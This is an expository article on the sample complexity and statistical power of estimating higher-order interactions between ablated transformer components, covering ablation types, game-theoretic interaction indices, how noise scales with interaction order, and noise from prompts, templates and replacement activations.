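# Sample complexity and statistical power in estimating higher-order interactions between model components

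## Interactions between ablated components and the statistics used to judge them

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain what a neural network does in terms of its internal parts. One of their basic experiments, also used in neuroscience and genetics, is to switch off a part and measure how much worse the system performs. Switching off two parts at once often has a different effect from the sum of their separate effects. This difference is called an interaction, and larger groups of parts have higher-order interactions.

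Measuring an interaction requires more than one run because it is calculated by subtracting several measured outputs from one another. Each output varies from prompt to prompt, so the result can be badly wrong even when every individual measurement looks precise. Statistical methods can estimate the likely error and how many prompts and model runs are needed to reduce it.

### Components, ablation and the metric

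Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer is a stack of layers, each with several attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of neurons that processes each position separately. A component is any part an experimenter can intervene on, such as a head, an MLP layer or a single neuron. Much of the evidence comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads in total.

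Ablating a component means replacing its activation, the numbers it outputs on a given prompt, while the rest of the network runs as usual. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts of the network may rely on the component's usual output as a constant offset. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, suspected this was why zero ablation gave them noisy results. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces the activation with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes only the part of the activation that varies across those prompts.

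A third option, called patching or resample ablation, is to replace the component's value with the value it takes on another prompt. This lets the experimenter control exactly which information is removed. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of running "The Colosseum is in" with activations from "The Louvre is in", which changes the landmark but keeps the language and sentence type the same.

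Mean ablation inserts one average activation, while resample ablation inserts many different activations and averages their effects. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) stresses this difference. Because later layers are nonlinear, the two methods can give different results. An interaction is therefore always defined relative to a particular kind of ablation.

Patching can also go in two directions, denoising and noising. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes a denoising procedure with three runs: one on a clean prompt, one on a corrupted prompt with its key words swapped, and one on the corrupted prompt with a single component's activation restored from the clean run. Noising starts from the clean run and inserts corrupted activations. Everything below follows the noising direction, in which the experimenter starts with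 the intact network and removes parts of it.

The metric is the number the experimenter computes from the model's output. Wang and colleagues gave the model unfinished prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". A language model gives every token a raw score, its logit, and then converts the scores to probabilities. The logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A difference of 3.0 means the model rates "Mary" about twenty times as probable as "John", and a difference of 1.5 means about four and a half times. Zhang and Nanda recommend this metric over the probability of the right token, partly because probability can miss components that lower the model's preference for the right answer.

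### From main effects to interactions

Write $Y(R)$ for the mean metric over a set of prompts when the components in the set $R$ are ablated and all others are intact. $Y(\emptyset)$ is then the metric of the untouched model. The main effect of component $A$ is the drop $Y(\emptyset) - Y(A)$. The interaction of $A$ and $B$ is the joint drop minus the two single drops:

$$I(AB) = [Y(\emptyset) - Y(AB)] - [Y(\emptyset) - Y(A)] - [Y(\emptyset) - Y(B)] = Y(A) + Y(B) - Y(\emptyset) - Y(AB).$$

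Suppose $Y(\emptyset) = 3.0$, $Y(A) = 2.9$, $Y(B) = 2.8$ and $Y(AB) = 1.5$. Ablating $A$ alone lowers the logit difference by 0.1, and ablating $B$ alone lowers it by 0.2, so someone ablating one component at a time would conclude that neither matters much. Ablating both lowers it by 1.5, half its original value, and the interaction is $1.5 - 0.1 - 0.2 = 1.2$. Equivalently, ablating $A$ lowers the logit difference by 0.1 when $B$ is intact and by 1.3 when $B$ is also ablated, and these two drops differ by 1.2.

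A positive interaction like this one is a sign of backup. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name to the output only after the heads that normally do so have been ablated. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that ablating three main heads and eight backups together on this task lowered the logit difference by 1.30, while the drops from ablating each of the eleven heads alone summed to 0.67.

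Besides backup, heads that hurt the task can also produce a positive sign. Such a head has a negative main effect, and if its harm shrinks once another head is removed, the formula gives a positive number. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) found eight such pairs in the same circuit.

A negative interaction means that the joint drop is smaller than the sum of the single drops. The clearest case is two components in series, where $B$ takes $A$'s output as its input. Ablating either one removes the effect of both, so ablating the other as well adds nothing. If $Y(\emptyset) = 3.0$ and the other three values are all 1.0, each single drop is 2.0, the joint drop is also 2.0, and the interaction is $-2.0$, because the sum counts the same damage twice. Heimersheim and Nanda call the serial structure an AND gate and the backup structure an OR gate. Real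 circuits rarely match either structure exactly, and a moderately negative value may reflect only a partial overlap between two effects.

The definition extends to a set $S$ of $k$ components:

$$I(S) = -\sum_{R \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|R|}\, Y(R).$$

With $k = 1$ this is the main effect, and with $k = 2$ it is the pair interaction. With $k = 3$ it is how much the interaction between $A$ and $B$ changes when $C$ is also ablated. For example, if any one of three components is enough for the task, the metric might stay at 3.0 until all three are ablated and then fall to 0. All main effects and pair interactions would then be zero, so a search over pairs would miss the third-order interaction of 3.0.

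Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the terms of all orders add up exactly to the joint drop:

$$Y(\emptyset) - Y(S) = \sum_{\emptyset \neq T \subseteq S} I(T).$$

In the first example this is $0.1 + 0.2 + 1.2 = 1.5$. By the same identity, a single joint ablation measures only the sum of such terms. Eleven heads have 2,047 terms, of which 2,036 are interactions, and the excess of 0.63 that Gong and colleagues measured is the sum of all 2,036. Separating them takes many more runs. An interaction of order $k$ is a signed sum of $2^k$ outputs, and independent noise in those outputs accumulates, so high-order interactions are harder to measure as well as more numerous.

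### Three quantities with one name

Papers use "the interaction between $A$ and $B$" to mean at least three quantities, and an estimator that works well for one can be useless for another.

The narrowest is the per-prompt interaction, with all $2^k$ runs on the same prompt. It describes what the model does with that one sentence.

The mean interaction over a distribution of prompts is the same whether one averages the outputs first or computes the interaction on each prompt and then averages, because the formula only adds and subtracts. But the mean can hide variation between prompts. A pair with an interaction of $+1.2$ on half of the prompts and $-1.2$ on the other half has a mean of zero. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked one of their results both on average and on individual prompt pairs. Ablating all 144 heads hurt the model less on average than ablating only the 26 heads of the circuit,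 and this held on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs.

A mean also depends on the prompts used to compute it. Wang and colleagues report a logit difference of 3.56 for the intact model over 100,000 sentences from 15 templates, while Gong and colleagues report 2.57 for the same model and task with one template. There is no reason to expect interactions computed from such numbers to carry over from one set of prompts to another.

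Both of these quantities keep every other component intact. The remaining one averages the interaction over the possible states of the others, and it comes from cooperative game theory, where the components are players and a subset of intact components is a coalition. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ components and $v(T)$ the metric when the components in $T$ are intact and all the rest are ablated. The interaction of a set $S$ of $s$ components, in the presence of a coalition $T$ of $t$ others, is the discrete derivative

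$$\Delta_S v(T) = \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(T \cup L).$$

The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices, which Roubens and Grabisch (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, derived from axioms, are two weighted averages of this derivative:

$$I_{\text{Shapley}}(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \frac{t!\,(n-s-t)!}{(n-s+1)!}\, \Delta_S v(T), \qquad I_{\text{Banzhaf}}(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \frac{1}{2^{\,n-s}}\, \Delta_S v(T).$$

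The weights in each formula sum to one, so Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal interpret the index as an expected value over random coalitions in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*. For Shapley, one draws how many other components stay intact, with every number equally likely, and then draws which ones. For Banzhaf, a fair coin toss determines whether each other component stays intact.

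The Shapley and Banzhaf weights of the intact state differ by a much larger factor in a large network than in a small one. Take the backup pair from above in a network with two other components, $C$ and $D$, and suppose that the pair's interaction has magnitude 1.2 when $C$ and $D$ are both intact and is zero in the other three states. The intact state has a Shapley weight of 1/3 and a Banzhaf weight of 1/4, so the Shapley average has magnitude 0.4 and the Banzhaf average 0.3. For one pair among the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the state with all 142 other heads intact has a Shapley weight of 1/143 and a Banzhaf weight of $2^{-142}$. About 96 percent of the Banzhaf weight falls on states with between 59 and 83 of those 142 heads intact. With about half of its heads ablated, the model may no longer do the task at all, so a Banzhaf index near zero is compatible with strong backup in the working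 model.

The indices also don't generally sum to the total effect, whereas the $I(S)$ sum to it exactly. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) point out in *Faith-Shap* that the Shapley values of single players already sum to the total effect, so adding the interactions gives a different total unless the interactions sum to zero.

Then there is the sign. The game-theoretic formulas track which components are retained, while $I(S)$ tracks which ones are ablated. With all other components intact, the two are related by

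$$I(S) = (-1)^{k+1}\, \Delta_S v(N \setminus S),$$

so they agree for odd orders and have opposite signs for even ones. The backup pair with $I(AB) = 1.2$ has a discrete derivative of $-1.2$, and Fujimoto and colleagues would describe it as redundant. The word "redundancy" is no guide, because some ablation studies attach it to the opposite case. In *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, it stands for a joint drop that undershoots the sum. The only safe course is to look at the formula.

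### Judging an estimate

An interaction measured on a finite set of prompts is an estimate. The variance of the per-prompt interactions is their average squared distance from their mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The standard error is the standard deviation of the estimate across repeated experiments with fresh prompts. For a mean over $m$ independent prompts, it is the per-prompt standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{m}$. If the value of 1.2 above came from 100 independent prompts whose interactions had a standard deviation of 2.0, its standard error would be 0.2.

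A 95 percent confidence interval is a range computed from the data by a procedure that, over many repetitions, produces ranges containing the true value 95 percent of the time. For a mean, it is roughly the estimate plus or minus two standard errors, here 0.8 to 1.6. The 95 percent guarantee applies to the procedure, not to any one range. The review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* reports that a high proportion of respondents overstate how certain it is that a given interval contains the true value.

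A significance threshold is the rate of false alarms that a researcher accepts in advance. At the usual 5 percent, the researcher reports an interaction only if an estimate at least as far from zero as the observed one would occur less than 5 percent of the time when the true interaction is zero. Power is the probability that the test detects an interaction of a given true size. With a standard error of 0.2, a test at the 5 percent threshold would detect a true interaction of 0.4 only about half the time, so failing to find it would be weak evidence that it is absent.

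All of these terms assume some source of randomness, and estimates of interactions have two. One is the choice of prompts. Measuring a pair interaction with everything else intact takes four kinds of run (neither component ablated, each ablated alone, and both ablated). All four can be carried out in full, so the main remaining question is whether the prompts represent the distribution of interest. Using more prompts reduces the error from this source.

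The other source of error is the choice of subsets. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) note in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* that an exact Shapley or Banzhaf index needs the metric on all $2^n$ subsets of components. For 144 heads, that is about $2 \times 10^{43}$ subsets. In practice, researchers run a small sample of them and estimate the rest. This introduces error even on a single prompt with no other noise, and a confidence interval that reflects only the spread between prompts leaves it out.

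Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, computed Shapley values and interactions for eight pairs of sensory neurons in the nematode *C. elegans*. They used data from earlier experiments in which researchers destroyed neurons with a laser and counted how often the worms reached an attractant. The eight pairs can be intact or destroyed in 256 combinations, and the data covered 31 of them. A regression model, which accounted for 65 to 80 percent of the variance in a cross-validation test, predicted the other 225. Testing more worms under the same 31 conditions would have made those measurements more precise, but the results for the other 225 would still have been predictions.

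## How noise grows with the order of the difference

Even when an experimenter measures every output an interaction requires, instead of predicting some of them, each measurement is noisy. An interaction of order $k$ adds and subtracts $2^k$ of these outputs. Subtraction removes variation that the outputs share, but not their independent noise. The noise in an interaction therefore depends on how many outputs it combines and how much of their variation they share.

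### Independent noise

A condition is one combination of intact and ablated components, and each output in the interaction comes from a different condition. Assume that runs vary around the true mean of their condition with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every condition, and that errors are independent across runs. The experimenter averages $n$ runs per condition.

The average of $n$ independent runs has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Variances add when one adds independent quantities, and they also add when one subtracts them, because a minus sign in front of an error leaves its square unchanged. A main effect compares two conditions and therefore has variance $2\sigma^2/n$. A pair interaction compares four and has $4\sigma^2/n$, and in general

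$$\text{Var}[\hat I(S)] = \sum_{R \subseteq S} (\pm 1)^2\, \frac{\sigma^2}{n} = \frac{2^k \sigma^2}{n},$$

where the hat marks an estimate. The standard error is the square root of this, so each additional order multiplies it by $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41.

The same formula appears in research on interactions between parts of a network's input. In *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024) mask words or image patches instead of ablating heads. They prove that if normally distributed noise with variance $\sigma^2$ is added to every output, an interaction of order $k$ has variance $2^k\sigma^2$. To reduce the effect of this noise, they fit an extra error term to each output, capped at 2 percent of the gap between the outputs on the full and fully masked inputs. If the noise in each output has a standard deviation of 2 percent of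 that gap, the standard deviation of an interaction is 11 percent of the gap at order 5 and 64 percent at order 10.

They also compared pairs of models trained for the same task and found that the models shared low-order interactions more often than high-order ones. Noise would produce this pattern, but so would genuine high-order interactions that only one of the two models has learned.

Noise can also distort which orders appear to matter. Ten units form 45 pairs but 210 groups of six, and each group of six has a noisier interaction than any pair. If the outputs were only independent noise, the total size of the interactions would peak at order 6. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, found that medium orders similarly dominated in untrained networks with random weights. A concentration of interactions at the middle orders is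 therefore weak evidence that a network has learned anything of that complexity.

So far the number of runs per condition has stayed the same. In practice the limit is more often the total number of runs, $N$. Splitting $N$ runs evenly over $2^k$ conditions leaves $n = N/2^k$ for each, and substituting this gives

$$\text{Var}[\hat I(S)] = \frac{2^k \sigma^2}{N/2^k} = \frac{4^k \sigma^2}{N}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{2^k \sigma}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

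One factor of $2^k$ comes from having more noisy terms and the other from having fewer runs for each term. The standard error now doubles with every order. With $\sigma = 1$:

| Order | Conditions | Standard error with 100 runs per condition | Runs per condition out of 800 | Standard error with 800 runs in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.14 | 400 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.20 | 200 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.28 | 100 | 0.28 |
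| 4 | 16 | 0.40 | 50 | 0.57 |

The last column assumes a separate experiment of 800 runs for each order. Often a researcher runs the four conditions of a pair and estimates the main effects from the same data. The precision of those estimates depends on the definition of "main effect". The drop from ablating $A$ while $B$ stays intact uses only two of the four conditions, or 400 of the 800 runs, and has a standard error of 0.10. The interaction's standard error of 0.14 is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large. Many statisticians instead define the main effect of $A$ as the average of its effects with $B$ intact and with $B$ ablated. That average uses all 800 runs and has a standard error of 0.07, half that of the interaction.

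Both growth rates appear in a real genetic data set. *The Context-Dependence of Mutations* (Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan, 2016) analyses measurements of a potassium channel, a protein in cell membranes, with all 16 combinations of four mutations. Effects computed relative to the unmutated protein had typical errors of 0.26, 0.42, 0.60 and 0.81 for orders 1 to 4, rising by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{2}$ per order. Averaging each effect over the states of the other mutations gave errors of 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.81, doubling with each order. The errors are equal at order 4 because no other mutations are left to average over.

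The fourth-order interaction was nevertheless easy to detect. Its value was 19.07, about 24 times its error. Single mutations changed the unmutated protein by 6.94 on average, about 27 times the typical first-order error. From order 1 to order 4, the noise tripled and the effects nearly tripled.

### Runs that share prompts

These formulas require the errors in different conditions to be unrelated. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023), which measures interactions between stones on a Go board, explicitly assumes in its derivation that the outputs for different masked inputs are independent. Ablation experiments often break this assumption on purpose by running every condition on the same prompts. Some prompts are easier for the model than others, and a prompt with a high logit difference in the intact model will usually still have a fairly high one after a single head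 is ablated.

Write $y(R)$ for the metric on one prompt when the components in $R$ are ablated, and $s_R$ for the sign, $+1$ or $-1$, that this output carries in the interaction formula. The covariance of two outputs measures how far they rise and fall together from prompt to prompt; it equals their correlation times their two standard deviations. With $n$ independent prompts, each used in every condition, the general formula is

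$$\text{Var}[\hat I(S)] = \frac{1}{n}\left[\sum_{R} \text{Var}\,y(R) + \sum_{R \neq R'} s_R\, s_{R'}\, \text{Cov}\big(y(R), y(R')\big)\right].$$

A positive covariance between outputs with opposite signs lowers the variance, and one between outputs with the same sign raises it.

Ignoring the covariances can give the wrong variance even when the runs are independent. Otwinowski (2018), in *Biophysical inference of epistasis and the effects of mutations on protein stability*, estimated interactions between pairs of mutations from the values of the double mutant and the two single mutants, each expressed relative to the unmutated protein. The paper's variance formula adds the variances of these three relative values. Each includes the noise of the unmutated protein, so the sum counts that noise three times, although it enters the final difference only once. With ablations, three drops from a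 common baseline each have variance $2\sigma^2/n$, so the same mistake gives $6\sigma^2/n$ for the pair interaction instead of the correct $4\sigma^2/n$.

The effect of sharing prompts is simplest to see when every condition has variance $\sigma^2$ and every two conditions have the same correlation $\rho$. Half of the signs are plus and half are minus, so they sum to zero. For any one condition, the signs of all the others must then sum to the opposite of its own. The covariance terms therefore add up to $-2^k \rho\,\sigma^2$, and the variance becomes

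$$\text{Var}[\hat I(S)] = \frac{2^k \sigma^2 (1-\rho)}{n}.$$

With a correlation of 0.9, sharing prompts cuts the variance to a tenth. In the example with 800 runs, the standard error of a pair interaction falls from 0.14 to 0.045. The variance falls by the same proportion at every order, so third-order interactions remain noisier than pair interactions.

A simulation from psychology shows the same gain as an increase in statistical power. The MRC CBU tutorial *Is it really difficult to detect interactions?* simulates an experiment with two factors and 40 measurements. When every measurement came from a different person, the tests detected main effects and interactions each about 35 percent of the time. When the same people went through all four conditions, with a correlation of 0.5 between their measurements, this rose to about 60 percent for both.

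In the tutorial, repeating only one of the factors within each person still made the interaction easier to detect. The equivalent in a network uses one set of prompts for the intact model and the ablation of $A$, and another set for the ablation of $B$ and the joint ablation. A prompt's overall difficulty cancels within each set. But if the effect of $A$ varies from prompt to prompt, its average will differ between the two sets by chance, and this difference will look like an interaction. Running all four conditions on every prompt removes that error as well.

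Sharing prompts can reduce noise more than the case of equal correlations suggests. Suppose each prompt has its own overall difficulty, its own effect of $A$ and its own effect of $B$, and the two effects add exactly on every prompt. The interaction is then zero on every prompt, so its estimate has no variance, however much the prompts differ.

For example, suppose all four conditions have variance 1, and the correlation is 0.8 between conditions that differ in one component and 0.6 between conditions that differ in both. Exactly additive effects can produce these correlations. In the general formula, the variances contribute 4, the covariances between outputs with the same sign contribute $+2.4$, and those between outputs with opposite signs contribute $-6.4$, so the interaction has zero variance. It is therefore less noisy than the main effect of $A$, which has variance $0.4/n$ in the same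 data. With the average correlation of 0.73, the simpler formula would have given the interaction a variance of about $1.07/n$ instead of zero.

An estimate from shared prompts is the average of $n$ per-prompt interactions, so its variance is the variance of those interactions divided by $n$. Whether this variance grows with the order of the difference depends on how the components work together.

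Suppose a network's metric is $u$ when it does the task and 0 when it fails, and $u$ varies between prompts with variance $\sigma^2$. If $A$ and $B$ act in series, ablating either one brings the metric to 0, so both main effects are $u$, the interaction is $-u$, and all three are equally noisy. If $A$ and $B$ back each other up perfectly, only the joint ablation has an effect. The main effects are then exactly zero on every prompt, while the interaction is $u$, and its estimate from $n$ prompts has variance $\sigma^2/n$. The same holds for the highest-order interaction in a group of any size where one surviving component is enough. A larger group needs more runs per prompt, so a fixed total of $N$ runs covers fewer prompts and the variance becomes $2^k\sigma^2/N$, which is still far below $4^k\sigma^2/N$.

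Many experiments combine shared prompts with some noise that is new in every run, for example because the experimenter draws a fresh replacement activation each time. Let $V_k$ be the variance across prompts of the true per-prompt interaction, and let $\sigma_{\text{run}}^2$ be the variance of the fresh noise. With one run per prompt and condition,

$$\text{Var}[\hat I(S)] = \frac{V_k + 2^k \sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{n}.$$

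Only the second term must double with each order. The first can rise, fall or vanish.

Disturbances in the input that all runs share can make noise grow with order. *Bayesian Neural Networks Avoid Encoding Complex and Perturbation-Sensitive Concepts* (2023) analyses a small random perturbation of the input, for interactions that behave like a product of one factor per input variable. The variance divided by the squared strength of the interaction is $(1+r^2)^k - 1$ at order $k$, where $r$ is the standard deviation of the perturbation divided by the distance between an input's value and its masked value. Using the same perturbed input in every run does not cancel this error, because the perturbation changes the interaction itself. The growth is slow when $r$ is small. For $r = 0.1$, the relative variance is 0.010 at order 1 and 0.062 at order 6, about six times as much. The variance from independent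 noise would grow 32-fold over the same range.

The warning that interactions are far noisier than main effects is therefore correct when most of the noise is independent between runs. It is also correct when conditions use different prompts, because prompt difficulty then acts as independent noise. It can be false when all conditions share prompts and the independent noise is small, and it is certainly false when the effects are nearly additive on each prompt. Researchers with per-prompt results can check by computing the main effects and the interaction on each prompt and comparing their standard deviations across prompts.

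### The dispute over scale

Some textbooks on experimental design appear to contradict the doubling of the standard error. They deal with factorial experiments, which test combinations of several factors with two states each. The $2^k$ conditions of an ablation experiment have this form, and the design is balanced if every condition gets the same number of runs. The usual analysis fits a regression, a weighted sum of terms that predicts the output. It codes each component as $-1$ in one state and $+1$ in the other, and the term for a group of components is the product of their codes. In a balanced design, the estimated coefficient for a group $S$ is

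$$\hat\theta_S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i \prod_{j \in S} z_{ij},$$

where $y_i$ is the output of run $i$ and $z_{ij}$ is the code of component $j$ in that run. The product is always $+1$ or $-1$. Each of the $N$ runs therefore enters with weight $1/N$ or $-1/N$, and with independent noise the variance is $N \cdot \sigma^2/N^2 = \sigma^2/N$. The order of the interaction makes no difference.

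This is the basis for the claim that, in a balanced design with effect coding, a coefficient of a given size has the same power whether it belongs to a main effect or to an interaction of any order. CADIO's *What is gained by using effect coding rather than dummy coding*, a page from a centre that promotes factorial trials of behavioural treatments, cites a 2018 textbook by Linda Collins for this claim. CADIO adds that nobody knows whether interactions in behavioural science tend to be as large as main effects, and that two definitions of an interaction are in wide use.

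However, the coefficients must be rescaled to give differences in the output. Going from $-1$ to $+1$ is a step of two, so the change in output caused by one component is twice its coefficient. The difference of differences for a pair is four times its coefficient, and for order $k$ the multiplier is $2^k$. Multiplying an estimate by $2^k$ multiplies its variance by $4^k$, so $\sigma^2/N$ becomes $4^k\sigma^2/N$ again. *CUBE* (Kim, Choi and colleagues) makes the same conversion for interactions between input features. Its error comes from the choice of subsets, not prompts, but the conversion also multiplies the mean squared error by $4^k$.

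The statistician Andrew Gelman has argued the opposite side of the dispute. Gelman (2018), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, simulated 1,000 observations with $\sigma = 10$ and no true effects, and fitted regressions with three codings:

| Codes for the two states | Standard error, main effect | Standard error, interaction | What the main-effect coefficient measures |
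|---|---|---|---|
| $-0.5$ and $+0.5$ | 0.63 | 1.26 | Effect averaged over both states of the other factor |
| 0 and 1 | 0.89 | 1.26 | Effect when the other factor is at 0 |
| $-1$ and $+1$ | 0.31 | 0.31 | Half of the averaged effect |

The interaction coefficient is the full difference of differences in the first two rows and a quarter of that in the last. In a later post replying to critics, Gelman points out that changing from the first coding to the last shrinks each coefficient and its standard error by the same factor, so their ratio and the power stay the same.

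Lumley (2020), in *most multifactor intervetions have interactions*, checked this on 4,000 simulated observations. With codes 0 and 1, the estimated interaction was 0.933 with a standard error of 0.0645. With codes $-1$ and $+1$, it was 0.233 with a standard error of 0.0161. Both estimates lie 14.46 standard errors from zero. *On the relation between interactions* shows more generally that, with any number of two-state factors, deleting the highest-order term leaves the same reduced model under either coding. A test of that term must therefore give the same answer under both.

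Both sides therefore agree about any given data set but differ over which effects count as equally large. Under the textbook claim, an interaction equals a main effect when their $\pm 1$ coefficients are equal, which makes the difference of differences twice the averaged main effect. Gelman's typical interaction is half the main effect in output units, so its $\pm 1$ coefficient is only a quarter as large, which gives the factor of 16 in sample size.

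The tutorial from MRC CBU objects that interactions involve no more subtraction than main effects, because in a two-factor experiment both add two conditions and subtract two. This is true of averaged main effects when all the contrasts use the same scale, but not of the main effects in most ablation studies, which compare two conditions and ignore the rest.

*Do factorial designs really provide equal power for interactions as main effects?* (Jones, 2025) gives an example in which the main effects and the interaction have equal $\pm 1$ coefficients. The average output is 0.5 with no treatment or either treatment alone, and 2.5 with both. Over 10,001 simulated experiments of 36 observations each, the power was 83 percent for each main effect and 82 percent for the interaction. Jones considers such cases contrived, because treatments usually do something on their own.

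This pattern is more plausible in neural networks. If the treatments are ablations, two components form a perfect backup pair when ablating either one alone has no effect but ablating both has a large effect. Two components in perfect series also have coefficients of equal size under $\pm 1$ coding, because ablating one has no effect once the other is gone. Real circuits only approximate these structures, but they can come close. The backup pair from earlier, with outputs of 3.0, 2.9, 2.8 and 1.5, has coefficients of magnitude 0.35 for $A$, 0.40 for $B$ and 0.30 for the interaction.

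Output units are the natural choice for ablation studies, because a loss of 0.5 in the logit difference is the same loss whether it comes from a main effect or an interaction. On that scale, independent noise doubles the standard error with each order. A large interaction can still be easier to detect than a small main effect. With 200 independent runs in each of the four conditions and $\sigma = 1$, the backup pair's interaction of 1.2 has a standard error of 0.14, which puts it 8.5 standard errors from zero. The main effect of $A$, with $B$ intact, has a smaller standard error of 0.10, but the effect is only 0.1, so the experiment would usually miss it.

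## Where the noise in ablation measurements comes from

The variances in the formulas above must come from something other than chance inside the model, because a forward pass, the calculation that turns a prompt into logits, involves no random step. Running it twice in the same way normally gives identical numbers. *Factorized Context Attention* (2026) reports a check of this on the language model Qwen3-4B, in which repeating a batch of prompts unchanged left every score the same.

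Noise in an ablation study is variation in the result caused by choices the experimenter could just as well have made differently. A different sample of prompts, wording, replacement activation or order of arithmetic operations would each have given a slightly different estimate of the interaction. Calculating an interaction involves subtracting runs from one another, which cancels any error that shifts them all equally. Averaging over more prompts may reduce what is left, but some errors remain after both steps.

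### Prompts

Running every condition on the same prompts cancels differences in overall difficulty, but an ablation may do more damage on some prompts than on others. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation in GPT-2 small for edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another. For each edge and each input, they replaced the signal on the edge with its value from a corrupted prompt, then subtracted the clean output from the resulting output. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across inputs was often close to half its mean effect. Each effect is a difference between two runs on the same input, so pairing runs by prompt does not remove this variation.

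For a single edge, this noise is manageable, because averaging over 25 independent prompts brings the standard error down to 10 percent of the mean effect. But GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and researchers usually keep only the highest-scoring ones as the circuit, the part of the network they consider responsible for the task. Small errors then move edges across the cut-off.

Méloux and colleagues resampled their prompts with replacement 100 times (the bootstrap) and searched for a circuit in each resampled dataset, using a fast gradient-based method. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one. The mean index over all models and tasks was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72 percent of their edges.

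Individual scores vary widely around the mean. GPT-2 small scored 1.00 on subject-verb agreement and 0.67 on the task with Mary and John, while Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a newer and larger model, scored 0.33 on a task about comparing years. Some of the low scores partly reflect how small the circuits were. On the Mary and John task, the Llama model's circuits had between 3 and 12 edges, depending on the search settings. Two six-edge circuits that share five edges have an index of only 0.71.

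These figures describe main effects, and an interaction can vary more or less than that from prompt to prompt.

The metric can also add noise. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, ablated everything outside a known circuit and computed the percentage of the logit difference that remained on each prompt. A few prompts gave values in the tens of thousands of percent. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, studied a similar ratio and traced its extreme values mostly to prompts where the denominator was close to zero. Measuring an interaction in logits avoids this problem. A researcher who wants a percentage can average the numerator and denominator over prompts before dividing.

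### Templates

Researchers often generate prompts by filling names or nouns into a few fixed sentence templates. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 prompts for one task, built from several templates, and identified a circuit separately for each prompt. For GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Circuits also varied by template in Pythia-160M and for two other tasks.

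Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence without using ablation. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, they traced the signals that make each attention head attend where it does. On the Mary and John task, the circuits in GPT-2 small split cleanly by whether the right name comes first or second in the sentence, whereas those in Pythia-160M grouped by surface wording. One head in GPT-2 small that copies the right name to the output is in both of that model's circuits but receives very different signals in each.

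Pairing does not remove variation between templates, because all the runs on a prompt use the same template. Prompts from one template are not independent samples of a task. Suppose a pair's interaction is 1.2 in one group of templates and zero in another, and the task draws on both groups equally. A thousand prompts from the first group will give an estimate near 1.2 with a small standard error, although the mean for the task is 0.6. Adding prompts from that group only narrows the interval around 1.2. The experimenter needs more templates, and a confidence interval for the task has to account for the grouping of prompts by template.

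It is less clear how much templates matter once researchers average over many prompts. On the five combinations of model and task that Méloux and colleagues tested with both paraphrased prompts and bootstrapping, the mean overlap was 0.80 after paraphrasing and only 0.43 after bootstrapping. One possible reason for the high overlap after paraphrasing is that they averaged scores over a whole dataset before choosing a circuit, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts. Méloux and colleagues also did not paraphrase prompts for the subject-verb task, on which Wu and colleagues found the two separate groups.

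Components seem to carry over between prompt templates better than the connections between them do. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares circuits for original and reworded rating instructions in two larger models. The overlap in components stayed above 45 percent in every comparison, even where specific edges changed. Interactions may still change with the template when the list of important components does not, because they depend on how components feed into and compensate for one another.

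### The replacement activation

Zero ablation always inserts the same value, so it adds no random variation. Mean ablation also inserts a fixed value, but that value is estimated from a finite reference set. Miller and colleagues found that a circuit recovered a steadily larger share of the logit difference as they averaged over more prompts to compute the mean. The original study of that circuit had used about seven prompts per template.

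An error in the mean for component $A$ affects both $Y(A)$ and $Y(AB)$, which have opposite signs in the interaction, so the error cancels if it shifts both outputs equally. If ablating $B$ changes how strongly the network responds to $A$'s activation, part of the error remains. Testing on more prompts with the same reference set will not remove it.

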